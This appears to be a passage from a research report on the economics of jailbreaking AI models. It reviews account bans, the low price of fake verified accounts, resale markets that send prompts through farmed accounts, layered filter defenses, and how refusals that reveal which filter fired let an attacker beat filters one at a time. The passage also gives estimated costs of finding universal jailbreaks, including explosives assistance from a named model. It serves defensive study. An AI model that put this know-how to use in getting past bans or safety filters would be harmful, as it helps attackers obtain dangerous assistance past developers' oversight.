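I found no published figure for b, the chance of a ban. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that total covers every kind of violation and can't be turned into a rate without the number of failed jailbreaks. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about one appeal in nine. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues that researchers should compare attacks by the number of calls they make to the target model, because repeated adversarial queries can bring warnings, restrictions or suspension.

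The best evidence on the price of an account comes from social media. *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (The Star, 2025) reports a study in *Science* which found that a throwaway phone number for verifying a fake account typically costs less than 30 US cents. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025) gives a low of 8 cents.

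AI companies may check more than a phone number, but people do create AI accounts in bulk. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by Okta, which sells login security, describes an AI video service that received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses. It also describes sellers who collect free credits on fake accounts and send customers' prompts through those accounts. A jailbreaker who uses such a seller may not have to replace a banned account himself.

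Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the ban term directly, in hours instead of dollars. Testers look for jailbreaks on accounts that the developer never bans, and each time the developer would have banned an account, it adds a penalty to the testers' time. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by working out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. To judge whether the total would deter attackers, Clymer and colleagues use experts' estimates of how long different people would persist. Each increase in the time required therefore deters only some attackers.

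### Other models of repeated attempts

Recent work on jailbreaks has started to measure the attacker's effort as well as the success rate. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per attack by the success rate, giving q/v in the notation used here, and compares the result with the effort needed to attack an undefended model. If every attempt on the undefended model succeeds, the random draw among three safeguards scores 3 without bans. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a successful attack less credit the more queries it needed. Both measures would reflect the effect of a defense that only slows the attacker down, which the ordinary success rate misses.

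*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) studies layered defenses in computer security. If an attempt gets past each of n independent layers with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets past them all is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. With three layers and p = 1/3, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 31% of the time, compared with 98% when the defender draws one layer at random.

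Stacking filters helps much less against an attacker who can work on one filter at a time and remembers how he beat each one. On average, he fails six times before getting past all three, instead of 26. A refusal that reveals which filter caught the prompt gives him the information he needs to do this.

Lohn then adds a chance of detection at each failure and calculates as if every attacker failed the average number of times. This understates the danger, because attackers who get lucky early are far more likely to escape detection. For a single layer, the formula for success per account gives the correct chance of getting through undetected, with p in place of v and the detection rate in place of b. For n layers, the chance is that number raised to the power n.

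In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses, each of which takes 20 attempts to break on average, with a 5% chance of detection. He puts the chance of any breach below 5%. The corrected formula gives about one successful attacker in 22,000, which makes a breach almost certain, and the defender needs 22 defenses to bring the chance below 5%. Lohn's main conclusion still holds, since each extra defense roughly halves the number of successful attackers.

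In *Security Games with Layered Defenses*, Ling, Černý and colleagues (2026) model an attacker who chooses among several paths, each protected by controls that become harder to pass or lock him out after failures. In one example, the first attempt on path A succeeds 80% of the time and the second 60%, while the first attempt on path B succeeds 70% of the time. An attacker who fails once on path A should switch to path B, which raises his chance of success within two attempts from 92% to 94%. The difference is small here, but Ling and colleagues show that a defense designed without accounting for switching can do arbitrarily worse than the best one.

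For a jailbreaker, the other paths include other companies' models. Timm and colleagues warn that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model. They estimate with 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, finding it with their method would cost at least $14,200 in any one area. Bans and expensive accounts at those two companies would raise that cost, but an attacker who wanted help with explosives could get it from Grok 4.5 for an estimated $164.
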